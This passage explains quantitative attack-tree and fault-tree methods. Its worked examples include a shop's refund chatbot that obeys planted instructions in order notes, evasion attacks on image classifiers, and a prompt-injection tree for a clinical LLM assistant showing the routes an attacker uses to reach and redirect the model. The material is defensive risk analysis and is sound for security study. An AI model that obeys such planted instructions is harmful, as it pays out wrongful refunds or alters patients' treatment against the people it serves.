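3. At a, the intruder can pay 5 for the badge or go on without it for 7, so the answer is 5.

For probability, the value at each question is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. That gives 0.2 at c, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 at b, and (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.52 at a. Analysts can also use the diagram to rank the attacks by cost. The second-cheapest is {b, c}, which costs 7, so a defender who makes badges impossible to forge raises the intruder's lowest possible cost by only 2.

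Rauzy introduced this method for fault trees in 1993. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) and its expanded 2022 version extend it to a wide class of attack-tree measures. However, the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Its size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and the best order is very hard to find. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues report that diagrams for attack trees are often small in practice.

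They also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared nodes is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every tree. A method that was would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an attack tree. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of conditions, such as "x is true or y is false", can all be satisfied by some choice of true and false.

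The conversion can create two leaves for each variable, "x is true" and "x is false", and an OR gate that requires at least one of them. Each condition becomes another OR gate over the leaves that would satisfy it, and a single AND gate joins all the OR gates. With ten variables, every attack needs at least ten leaves. An attack with exactly ten exists only if some consistent set of choices satisfies every condition, so finding the smallest attack solves the puzzle. The difficulty comes from many gates sharing the same leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves separately that calculating the probability of the root is also NP-hard.

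Most real trees are not designed to be hard to calculate, and analysts can often limit the difficult calculation to part of the tree. If a branch shares no nodes with the rest of the tree, they can solve it separately and replace it with a single leaf that has the same value. Schneier's idea of using a finished tree's root value in a larger tree is sound only under this condition. If bribing the same secretary would help a spy get into both the safe and the computer, the trees for those two attacks share a node, and their root values are not enough to calculate the larger tree.

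Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's 2023 method avoids the diagram by keeping a symbol for each shared leaf until that leaf can no longer cause double counting. In the office example, with a standing for the badge, the turnstile and the door each have a probability of a + 0.2 − 0.2a, or 0.2 + 0.8a. Multiplying them gives 0.04 + 0.32a + 0.64a². Since "the badge works and the badge works" is the same as "the badge works", a² can be replaced by a, which leaves 0.04 + 0.96a. Putting in 0.5 for a gives 0.52. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree as long as the number of shared nodes stays limited. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's experiments, the method was considerably faster than an established program based on decision diagrams when few nodes were shared.

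Combining several quantities is difficult even without shared nodes. A rational attacker considers the likely gain, the cost, the chance of success, the chance of getting caught and the penalty. According to Kordy and colleagues, a group in Estonia proposed a way to calculate the attacker's expected profit from these quantities in 2006, but the method later turned out to be inconsistent with Mauw and Oostdijk's framework. Jürgenson and Willemson corrected it, but their exact calculation takes exponential time.

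### Uncertain values

All these methods assume that a value is available for every leaf. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) found that this is very difficult to achieve in practice. Data may exist for only some of the leaves, or for a node higher up, and different sources may contradict each other. Their method accepts values for any node, along with other known relationships between the steps, and looks for leaf values that fit.

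The shop could well be in this position. It may not know how often the model obeys planted instructions, but an audit could show that the model wrongly approves 10% of requests from customers with no right to a refund. If D is 0.04 in tests, the planted instructions must account for the rest. Solving 1 − (1 − x)(0.96) = 0.10 gives x = 0.0625 for the attack as a whole. If one request in five contains a planted instruction, the model must be obeying about 31% of them.

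Without such data, the analyst can use a range. If B could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the root's probability is between 0.0296 and 0.0776. The analyst only needs to calculate the two ends, because making a leaf more likely never makes the root less likely. Checking more refunds is the best repair in the table throughout this range, so the shop can choose it without knowing B precisely.

In *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) use fuzzy numbers, which give each possible value a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. They also show that calculating with uncertain values can give impossible results. Suppose bank robbers can get into the building in either 0 or 5 minutes, depending on the method, and opening the vault takes either 50 or 60 minutes, but nobody knows which. The fastest robbery then takes 50 or 60 minutes. An analyst who calculates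 the time for each attack separately and then compares them will also get 55 minutes, which wrongly assumes that the vault takes 60 minutes in one attack and 50 in the other. Dang and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method avoids this mistake when no nodes are shared. When nodes are shared, even decision diagrams do not prevent it.

### Leaves that depend on the same model

Independence is a reasonable assumption for broken rotors on the left and right engines, but much less so for leaves that depend on the same AI model. In the refund tree, the model's weaknesses affect both B and D. A long, confusing order history might make the model more likely both to obey a planted instruction and to get the deadline wrong.

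In that tree, assuming independence causes only a limited error because the two routes meet at an OR gate. The root value would be 0.03 if misreadings and successful attacks coincided as much as possible, and 0.05 if they never coincided. The estimate that assumes independence, 0.0488, is close to the top of that range.

Dependence distorts the result far more at an AND gate, where the protection comes entirely from the second event being unlikely. Suppose the shop replaces its human reviewers with a second copy of the same model. In tests on all kinds of unjustified requests, the reviewing model lets 5% through, so the shop sets C to 0.05 and calculates a root of 0.00488. The 5% is accurate for unjustified requests in general, but the reviewer receives only those the first copy has already let through, and C should be its failure rate on those. If that rate is 40%, the root is 0.4 × 0.0976,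 or about 0.039, which is eight times as high.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

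*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested what this means for combining models. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All fifteen failed together on 1.6% of the questions, whereas fifteen independent models that were each wrong half the time would all fail on only about 0.003%. Some questions are hard for every model, and an attacker who finds an order note that is just as hard for them can get past several of a shop's reviewers at once. Exam questions differ from refund requests, so the shop would need to measure how often its own reviewer fails on cases that fooled the first model.

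Both Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Dang et al. recommend handling dependent leaves by adding their common cause to the tree. The shop could add a leaf for "the note's wording deceives this family of models" and connect it to both the approval and the review. The remaining leaves would then be closer to independent. The shared leaf rules out the simple bottom-up method, so the analyst needs a decision diagram or something similar. This repair also works only for causes the analyst has thought of. Another option is a Bayesian network, which lets each event's probability depend directly on other events.

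### What the nodes and links mean

A calculation can follow all these rules and still produce a meaningless number if nobody has defined what the leaves represent. Oliveira and colleagues made this their main criticism when they compared attack trees with a formal theory of risk in 2025. They also found that some nodes name objects instead of events, and that the links between nodes have no fixed meaning.

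In Mauw and Oostdijk's PIN tree, intercepting transactions and exploiting weak encryption sit under an AND gate labelled "cryptoattack". The two children could be parts of the cryptoattack, causes of it, parts of the attacker's plan, or conditions that make a statement true. Their definition allows any of these readings because it specifies only which leaves are enough to reach the root.

The values are ambiguous for the same reason. An exact duration, unlike a likelihood, describes one particular event. A skill level describes the attacker, but the diagram doesn't show the attacker, the victim, the asset at stake or the vulnerability that makes a step possible. Even the rule of taking the largest probability at an OR gate relies on an unstated assumption that an attacker will choose the best option.

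Mantel and Probst (2019) had already rejected an earlier version of the charge that attack trees are ambiguous, arguing that Mauw and Oostdijk and others had since given them a precise mathematical meaning. That does not answer Oliveira and colleagues, who are asking what each leaf refers to, because the mathematics defines only which combinations of leaves make an attack succeed. Two trees can both have the form n ∨ (t ∧ p) and describe entirely different attacks.

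The refund calculation would fail in this way without its opening sentence, which defines every probability for a single request from a customer with no right to a refund. Without it, a reader might take A = 0.2 as the chance that a planted instruction arrives in a given month. Multiplying that by the chance that the model obeys one instruction would still give 0.06, but the result would not be the probability of any specific event.

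Oliveira and colleagues propose that analysts describe risks in a richer language with explicit attackers, victims, assets and events, and then generate attack trees from that description. They also suspect, but did not test, that two people who draw the same scenario separately will produce completely different trees. Their method would be a lot of work for a small shop with one chatbot. Writing each leaf as a full sentence that states the time period or kind of request it covers would remove much of the ambiguity with very little effort. However, it would not let software combine the tree with data from other sources, which is one of the main benefits Oliveira and colleagues hope for.

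## Adding defences, order and accidental failure

A plain attack tree has no nodes for the defender, does not show whether steps must happen in a particular order, and does not distinguish an attack from an accident. By 2014, Kordy and colleagues had counted more than 30 methods of modelling attacks and defences with tree-like diagrams, most of them extensions of Weiss's threat logic trees. For AI systems, the most useful extensions add countermeasures, ordered steps and accidental failures.

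### Attack-defence trees

The refund tree includes the shop's human check only in leaf C, where the check is missing. It therefore leaves out the case where someone checks carelessly, and the case where an attacker deliberately causes a careless check.

In 2010, Kordy, Mauw and two colleagues introduced attack-defence trees, which give the defender separate nodes. Any node can have a countermeasure from the other side, in which case it succeeds only if its own conditions are met and the countermeasure fails. An attack a with a countermeasure d is written a ∧ ¬d, meaning "a and not d". The countermeasure can have AND and OR branches and a countermeasure of its own, so the tree can include attacks on defences.

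```
R: the model wrongly approves a refund, and it is paid   [attacker]
 |
 x-- H: a person checks the payment                      [defender]
      |
      x-- T: the reviewer approves it without reading    [attacker]

x = countermeasure to the node above
```

The refund goes out if the model approves it (R) and either nobody checks it (¬H) or the check is worthless (T). The root is therefore R ∧ (¬H ∨ T), or equivalently R ∧ ¬(H ∧ ¬T). An attacker might bring about T by sending dozens of requests in one afternoon.

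In the earlier calculations, the probability of a wrong approval was 0.0976 without checks and 0.0488 with a perfect reviewer checking half of all refunds. If the reviewer misses one wrong refund in ten, the check stops only 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of them, and the probability rises slightly to 0.0537. The error matters much more if the shop checks 95% of refunds, because it then almost triples the probability, from 0.00488 to 0.0142. Even checking every refund can't bring the probability below 0.00976, so at some point the shop gains more from giving reviewers a lighter workload than from adding checks.

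Adding the check also changes the minimal cut sets, from {D} and {A, B} to {D, T} and {A, B, T}. Unlike the events in the original tree, H can undo a success, so the analyst has to decide which defences are in place before listing the attacks.

*Attack--Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (2010) connects these trees to game theory. In the games it describes, two players take turns, and one wins exactly when the other loses.

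### Sequential AND

An intruder needs a foothold on a computer before exploiting a flaw inside it, and the chatbot has to open a note before obeying it. A plain AND gate requires both steps but doesn't specify their order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave the first formal definition of a gate that does. Some earlier researchers had treated every AND gate as ordered, which is wrong for attacks whose steps can run at the same time.

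In Jhawar and colleagues' example, an attacker wants full control of a file server. The numbers are times in arbitrary units.

```
Take full control of the server (OR)
 |
 |-- Without logging in (sequential AND)
 |    |-- 1. Upload a list of trusted computers         3
 |    |-- 2. Use that trust to run ordinary commands    5
 |    |-- 3. Exploit a local flaw to gain full control  7
 |
 |-- By breaking the login check (AND)
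      |-- Exploit a flaw in the login service           8
      |-- Exploit a flaw in its encryption library      9
```

The steps of the first attack have to happen one after another, so their times add up to 15. The two steps of the second can run in parallel, so it takes as long as the slower step, 9. The fastest attack therefore takes 9.

Plain AND gates would give the wrong answer under either timing rule. If the analyst assumed that all steps ran in parallel, the first attack would appear to take 7, and the defender might rush to block it even though the login attack is faster. Assuming that all steps ran one after another would give times of 15 and 17, which overstates how long the defender has.

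Under Jhawar and colleagues' definition, an attack is a graph that shows which steps must come before others. Two trees are equivalent if they represent the same set of graphs. Swapping children therefore changes the attack under a sequential AND gate but not under a plain AND gate. For trees with no sequential gates, the definition agrees with Mauw and Oostdijk's, so existing trees keep their meaning.

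Fault trees have a similar gate, the priority AND, whose output occurs only if components fail in a given order. For the hot-water tank, the dangerous order is the relief valve first and then the heating. Suppose the valve and the heating each have a 0.1 probability of failing during a year, independently, with the same pattern of failure over time and no repairs. The probability that both fail is 0.01, and the probability that they fail in the dangerous order is half that, 0.005. A saboteur who knows the dangerous order will follow it, so the probability of sabotaging both would not be halved to account for order.

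### Attack-fault trees

A tired reviewer may approve a wrong refund with no attacker involved. An attack-defence tree includes only an attacker and a defender, so the analyst would have to record the lapse as a move by the attacker. An attack-fault tree has separate leaves for deliberate attack steps and accidental component failures. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) defines a simple version that joins both kinds with ordinary AND and OR gates. By that definition, the original refund tree is already an attack-fault tree, since a misread rule and a planted instruction appear under the same OR gate.

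In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's example, robbing a bank requires a disabled alarm and an open vault. The robber can hack the alarm, or the power can go out, either by accident or through sabotage. The robber can crack the vault, or the staff may have left it open. These options give six minimal cut sets. One consists of an accidental power cut and a vault left open, which counts as a robbery in this tree without any action by a robber, so a complete tree would need another leaf for somebody taking the money.

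In 2009, Nai Fovino and colleagues built the first of these combined trees by attaching attack trees to the leaves of a fault tree. As Kolb and colleagues explain, the method assumes that attackers want to force a failure the safety engineers have already identified. In the case study, that failure was a toxic spill at a chemical plant. The method suits this kind of attack, but it has no clear way to show an attack step that works only because something else has broken.

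Kumar and Stoelinga removed that restriction in 2017 by letting attacks and failures mix anywhere in the tree. They also included ordered gates, spare components, and profiles of the attacker's skills and resources. Their method converts the tree into a model that software can simulate over time to estimate an attack's cost, duration and likelihood. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg objects that these measures have no definition apart from the simulation model, which makes it hard to judge whether they describe the system's real vulnerability. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) added defences, with case studies from smart grids and aerospace.

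### When safety and security conflict

Kolb and colleagues describe four ways safety and security can interact, based on earlier work by Kriaa and colleagues. They can be independent. A measure for one can reinforce the other, as when a human check on refunds catches both planted instructions and honest mistakes. One can depend on the other. A car's braking software, for example, is safe only if nobody can tamper with it. Finally, they can conflict, which Kolb and colleagues call antagonism.

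Their example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. If F is a fire, L is a locked door and I is an intruder trying the door, harm occurs when (F ∧ L) ∨ (I ∧ ¬L). The tree needs a NOT gate because L contributes to one danger and prevents the other.

Suppose the probability of a fire in a given year is 0.001 and the probability of an intruder trying the door is 0.05. The root's probability is 0.001 if the door is always locked and 0.05 if it is always unlocked. These figures favour locking the door only because the root counts a burglary and a death as the same outcome. Kolb and colleagues criticise attack-fault trees for not distinguishing the two kinds of failure once the root has happened. Giving each kind its own root would distinguish them. Splitting L into "locked from outside" and "locked from inside" would also help, since a fire exit can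 be locked from outside but still open from inside.

The refund chatbot could have a similar conflict. Suppose the shop filters out order notes that look like instructions, which lowers the probability that a planted instruction reaches the model from 0.2 to 0.1. The filter also removes some genuine staff notes about refund deadlines, so the model misreads the rule in 7% of cases instead of 4%. The probability of a wrong approval is then 1 − (0.97 × 0.93) = 0.0979, slightly higher than the 0.0976 without the filter. A tree that covered only attacks would show the filter as an improvement.

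Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen methods, of which only five could represent all four interactions. None had introduced a new construct for these interactions. The case studies were mostly small, and the largest attack-fault tree had 24 gates.

### Feasibility ratings for road vehicles

Many security engineers object to giving attacks and accidental failures the same kind of number, because attackers respond to the defences. *Attack Tree* says that "attackers do not roll dice". The guide is published by itemis, a company that sells risk-analysis software.

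The car industry rates how easy an attack would be instead of how often it will happen. Its international cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), expresses risk in terms of an attack's impact and its feasibility, defined as how easy it is to carry out successfully. The standard requires engineers to analyse attack paths but, according to itemis, does not require them to use attack trees.

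Engineers can choose how to rate feasibility. One of the standard's example methods adds up points for five factors, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists as follows.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
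| Opportunity for access | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several paths lead to the same threat, engineers can use the rating of the easiest one. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a tool that scores each attack step on these factors and takes the path with the lowest total.

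Breier and Hou found that the result can depend more on assumptions about the attacker than on the component. In an invented example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's controller skip a security check. The attack always needs an expert (6 points), public knowledge (0) and specialised equipment (4).

| Attacker | Time | Access | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the method on their own car | 17 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
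| Follows a published method on their own car | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Follows it while servicing a customer's car | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follows it secretly on somebody else's car | 1 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The controller is the same in every row. Breier and Hou's own analysis of an electromagnetic attack also produced all four ratings. A rating can reasonably depend on the attacker, but two engineers who make different unstated assumptions will disagree about the same car. Two simpler methods in the standard avoid this disagreement by rating every attack that needs physical access as very low. These methods are worse, because they give an exposed port protecting the key to a whole fleet the same rating as a key in well-tested secure hardware.

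For the refund chatbot, the points method would rate a planted instruction as highly feasible, since anyone with a customer account can write an order note in minutes. It would not rate the misread refund rule, because that is an accident and nobody carries it out. The shop would have a feasibility rating for one cause and a probability of 0.04 for the other, with no way to combine them.

### Costs for attacks, probabilities for failures

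Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method gives each attack step a cost and each accidental failure a probability, and keeps the two separate all the way to the root. This produces a list of the attacker's best options, known as a Pareto front. An option is on the list if no other option improves on its cost or its probability of success without being worse on the other.

In a small example, a system has two components. Each component stops working only if it has a fault, with probability 0.5, and somebody attacks it, at a cost of 10. Disabling either component shuts down the system. An attacker who cannot see the faults has three options:

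- Do nothing, which costs 0 and never succeeds.
- Attack one component, which costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.5.
- Attack both, which costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.75.

An attacker who can see the faults does better by waiting to see which component has a fault and attacking only that component. This also succeeds with probability 0.75 but never costs more than 10. The average cost is 7.5, because a quarter of the time neither component has a fault and the attacker spends nothing. The model therefore includes the attacker's ability to take advantage of an accident, which a fixed probability of attack leaves out.

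The method also solves an earlier problem with the refund tree, where any cost assigned to the misread rule gave a misleading answer. Suppose the shop checks half of its refunds at random, and an attacker who spends 220 can reliably get the model to obey a planted instruction. The probability of a wrong refund is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 without an attack and 0.5 with one. The shop can see both its everyday losses and what an attacker could gain by spending 220.

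Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the method on a model of an oil pipeline that can leak because of accidents, cyberattacks or both. In the model, an attack's cost is the time it is expected to take, and the probability of a leak is for one year.

| Greatest cost to the attacker | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.0040 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

Most of the attacker's effort achieves very little until a small final addition makes a leak certain. An attacker who can spend 541 can therefore usually spend another 5. The operator still has to judge how likely an attack on the pipeline is, because the table does not give that probability.

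### A joint figure: the SAFT-GT toolchain

Other researchers do calculate one figure for attacks and accidents together. Nai Fovino and colleagues argued that the probability of an attack succeeding can be calculated the same way as the probability of a fault. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, but recommend using the result only to compare versions of the same system. Their software, SAFT-GT, builds attack-fault trees for systems that change while running. They tested it on a drone whose software can switch between a mission and a safety mode.

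A safety expert first draws a fault tree by hand. For the drone, the root might be "drone crashes into a person", with causes such as a damaged rotor or lost control messages. The expert marks the events that an attacker could also cause and specifies which part of the system the attack would have to affect. The rest is largely automatic:

1. The software examines the running system to find out which components exchange data and which versions of software libraries they use.
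2. It searches public databases for known flaws in those versions and builds an attack tree for each vulnerable component.
3. It adds ready-made branches for the steps between a broad event, such as "attacker floods the drone with messages", and a flaw in a particular library.
4. It attaches each attack tree wherever the flaw matches the target and the kind of damage that the safety expert specified.
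5. It calculates the average time until the root happens.

For example, one of the drone's libraries had a known flaw that lets an attacker flood a device with unwanted traffic. The software could attach this flaw under "messages get lost", alongside accidental causes such as a poor connection.

For attacks, the calculation uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely it is that somebody will exploit a known flaw. SAFT-GT assumes a constant rate of attack, set so that the probability of an attack within 30 days equals the EPSS score. If the score is p, the daily rate is −ln(1 − p)/30, where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0.1 gives a rate of about 0.0035 a day, or an average of about 285 days until an attack.

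That figure is a poor prediction for any particular drone, because the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world. The paper also describes EPSS in one place as covering 12 months instead of 30 days, which would make the average wait about twelve times as long. Pekaric and colleagues advise looking only at changes in the result, which avoids some of these problems. A new flaw that shortens the average time to a crash is a reason to investigate, even if the time is wrong. But comparisons can still mislead if attackers change their targets or a flaw is missing from the databases. A chatbot's tendency to obey planted instructions, for example, would be missing unless somebody had recorded it as a flaw in a particular product.

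In the drone test, SAFT-GT found 265 software dependencies and 77 relevant flaws. The largest fault tree grew from 33 nodes to 1,845, although some of the additions were probably false matches from a broad text search. The whole process took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the databases and listing the dependencies. Calculating the result for each tree took less than four seconds, so a system could repeat that step often.

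Pekaric and colleagues also presented the software to seven researchers at a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach as relevant or very relevant, but six were neutral about whether it was applicable in practice. They answered the question about applicability before the presentation on combining the trees, and none tried the software. One researcher was sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks never appear in public records. The evaluation did not compare the predicted failure times with real failures or attacks.

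## Trees for machine-learning systems: classifiers and a clinical assistant

SAFT-GT could attach attacks to a drone's fault tree because public databases list known flaws in software libraries. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, found no comparable catalogue of ways to fool an image classifier, so they measured their classifiers' weaknesses themselves. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, drew trees for a medical assistant built around a language model and took their numbers from similar flaws in ordinary software.

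### Evasion attacks on image classifiers

An evasion attack alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. In one experiment that Yamaguchi and Aoki cite, Tencent's security researchers made a Tesla's autopilot move into the opposite lane by putting three small circles on the road. The attacker first needs an alteration that fools the model, which researchers can test in a laboratory. The attacker must then get the altered input to the model, which may take ordinary hacking or putting stickers on a road sign. Yamaguchi and Aoki gave the first step, which involves machine learning, and the second, which is conventional, separate nodes.

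Each scenario in the trees is an AND gate with two children. One child lists the methods of altering an image that suit the scenario and takes the highest value among them. The other lists the conventional steps and multiplies their probabilities, because all of them must succeed. A method's value is its measured error rate multiplied by an ease-of-use factor. In the experiments, this factor was 0.9 for methods that come in a standard software library and 0.7 for the rest.

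Above the scenarios, the tree branches by type of attack, such as physical or digital alteration. The analyst weights each branch by how often attackers are likely to use it, and the node above takes the weighted average. The paper's worked example branches by what the attacker knows about the model.

```
Fool the classifier (weighted average)
 |
 |-- weight 0.1: use the model's internal details         0.0072
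 |
 |-- weight 0.3: practise on a substitute model (AND)     0.000216
 |    |-- Best method of altering the image               0.54
 |    |-- Three conventional steps, all needed            0.0004
 |
 |-- weight 0.6: learn from the model's answers (AND)     0.0225
      |-- Best method of altering the image               0.45
      |-- Get access to the model                         0.05
```

In the last branch, the attacker keeps sending images and adjusts them according to the model's answers. The better of two available methods fools the model half the time, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Multiplying by the 0.05 chance of getting access gives 0.0225. The weighted average at the root is then (0.1 × 0.0072) + (0.3 × 0.000216) + (0.6 × 0.0225), or about 0.0143. The paper prints 0.00109, which must be a mistake, because the last branch alone would contribute 0.00225 even with the smallest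 of the three weights.

Their second measure is the fewest queries an attacker must send to the model. Analysts calculate it the same way as the cost of the cheapest attack, but leave out attackers who already have the model's internal details. In the example, the substitute model needs 500 queries and the last branch needs 700, so the root value is 500. A company could use this figure to decide when to block an account.

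Yamaguchi and Aoki built trees of 58 to 77 nodes for classifiers of road signs, chest X-rays and clothing, then used the clothing tree to compare defences.

| Defence | Attack probability at the root |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 |
| Train the classifier on altered images | 0.00158 |
| Make a substitute model harder to train | 0.00104 |
| Make access to the model harder to get | 0.000538 |
| Block accounts that send more than 50 queries | 0.0000279 |
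| Train on altered images and limit queries | 0.0000131 |

Training on altered images, a standard defence, made the result worse. It stopped most attacks that used a substitute model, but one method that learns from the classifier's answers worked better after the retraining. Testing only the substitute-model attacks would have shown an improvement.

The success of the query limit is less convincing. The weights stay fixed when a defence blocks a branch, so the calculation assumes that attackers keep trying the blocked attack. In the worked example, blocking the last branch lowers the root's value from 0.0143 to about 0.0008. If the attackers who would have used that branch switched to attacks that use the model's internal details, as Schneier's thief would have, the root's value would be about 0.0051, more than six times as high. The calculation also assumes that nobody spreads the queries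 over several accounts.

Another weakness is that Yamaguchi and Aoki assumed probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1 for the conventional steps, whereas the error rates come from experiments, although on only 50 images. Because these probabilities are multiplied by the error rates, measuring the model carefully is not enough to make the root value accurate. Their trees also cover only evasion, leaving out attacks on the training data, theft of the model, and a classifier that misreads a dirty stop sign with no attacker involved.

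Other early work covered a wider range of attacks. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) used attack graphs and calculated a risk for each path. On one path, the attacker has to reach the stored training data before poisoning the model. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) organised attacks by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. Its method is to describe the system and its assets, then rate the risk at each node of the tree to find the overall risk.

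Hoseini and colleagues supported their analysis with a review of published papers. A review can show that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is to work against a particular system. Rating risk at every node can also count the same damage several times. If a stolen password leads to a leaked medical record, the leak is the harm, and rating the theft as harmful too counts that harm twice. Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid this double counting by rating damage only at the root.

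### A medical assistant with three roots

Nagaraja and Bahsi model a typical clinical assistant, not a particular product. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. A program called the orchestrator plans the work, fetches health records, calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and passes the material to a language model. The orchestrator also keeps intermediate results in memory, so text from one step can affect later ones.

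They drew one tree for each of three goals an attacker might have:

- **Interfering in medical procedures**, for example by changing a diagnosis or a drug dose.
- **Leaking health records**, for example by recovering another patient's text from a shared cache.
- **Disrupting access**, for example by sending the orchestrator's tools into an endless loop.

The trees combine conventional attacks, attacks on the model such as poisoned training data, and attacks that use manipulated text, such as prompt injection. Each path has preconditions that give the attacker a way in, an execution step that is the attack itself, and an impact, which is the damage once the attacker reaches the root. A sequential AND gate joins the preconditions to the execution step. In the prompt injection branch below, easier steps have higher scores.

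```
Interfere in medical procedures
 |
 |-- Prompt injection (sequential AND)
      |
      |-- 1. Control what reaches the model (OR)
      |    |-- Take over a user's account               2.84
      |    |-- Take over a user's computer              3.89
      |    |-- Be a malicious user                      2.84
      |    |-- Steal a session or API key               2.07
      |    |-- Intercept the web session                2.22
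      |
      |-- 2. Deliver the instruction (OR)
           |-- Directly, in a prompt                    3.89
           |-- Through a translator, database or tool   3.89
```

This division helps an analyst see what each defence would do. Stronger login checks make it harder for an attacker to get in, while a prompt filter makes it harder to use that access. Limiting which records the assistant can read would reduce the damage if both defences failed.

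### Putting vulnerability scores on a tree

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1, which calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit separately from how much damage it does. The formula for ease of exploitation is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are attack vector (AV), attack complexity (AC), privileges required (PR) and user interaction (UI). *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Bahar and Wazan, 2024) lists the values for each factor. The PR values apply when an attack stays within one system, as Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout.

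| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | anywhere on the network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, local access 0.55, physically present 0.22 |
| Complexity of the attack | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Action needed from a legitimate user | none 0.85, required 0.62 |

The easiest possible attack scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, the score falls to 2.84.

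For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a published software flaw that resembles the attack step and copy its ratings. An OR gate takes the largest score, because the attacker can choose the easiest option, and an AND gate takes the smallest, because the hardest step sets the difficulty. They also adjust the execution step's complexity to low if most of the ways in have low complexity, and to high otherwise, including when there is a tie.

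At the root, they add the impact:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one. The sum of impact and ease of exploitation is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Adding the impact only at the root lets several trees share the same attack step, since stealing a session is equally hard whether the attacker wants to read a record or change a prescription.

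Their small example has two ways in and one execution step.

1. The first way in scores 2.8 and has low complexity, while the second scores 1.6 and has high complexity. The OR gate takes 2.8.
2. One way in is low and one is high, so the execution step gets high complexity. (The paper calls this majority "tie-free", although it is a tie.)
3. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that the execution step then scores 2.1. The path takes the smaller of 2.8 and 2.1, which is 2.1.
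4. A high loss of confidentiality has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding 2.1 gives a final score of 5.7.

### Thirteen of fifteen branches tie

Nagaraja and Bahsi give thirteen of the fifteen main branches in the three trees the same final score, 7.5. The other two are intercepting the web session to interfere in treatment, at 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5. The scores therefore do not single out a few branches, although Nagaraja and Bahsi report that the attacks converge on a small number of dominant paths.

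They attribute the tie to their choice of serious attacks over the internet, with no defences in place and one high loss at each root. They argue that the trees still show where each weakness is, and that changes in a score matter more than the score itself. This is a reasonable defence of using the trees to compare repairs, but it does not help a hospital decide which of thirteen attacks to deal with first.

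The OR rule makes such ties likely because it takes the largest score among the alternatives. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues examined 113 flaws in software like that used in power grids, and at least a quarter had the maximum score for ease of exploitation. If each leaf independently had a one-in-four chance of the maximum score, a gate with five alternatives would reach it 76% of the time. Bahar and Wazan had already found that CVSS distinguished poorly between individual attacks on language models. The OR rule removes much of the variation that remains, although Nagaraja and Bahsi expected combining attacks into paths to solve the problem.

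The three roots also have the same impact score, 3.60, because each has one high loss and no others. A manipulated diagnosis that could kill a patient scores the same as a leaked or unavailable record because version 3.1 has no separate measure of physical harm.

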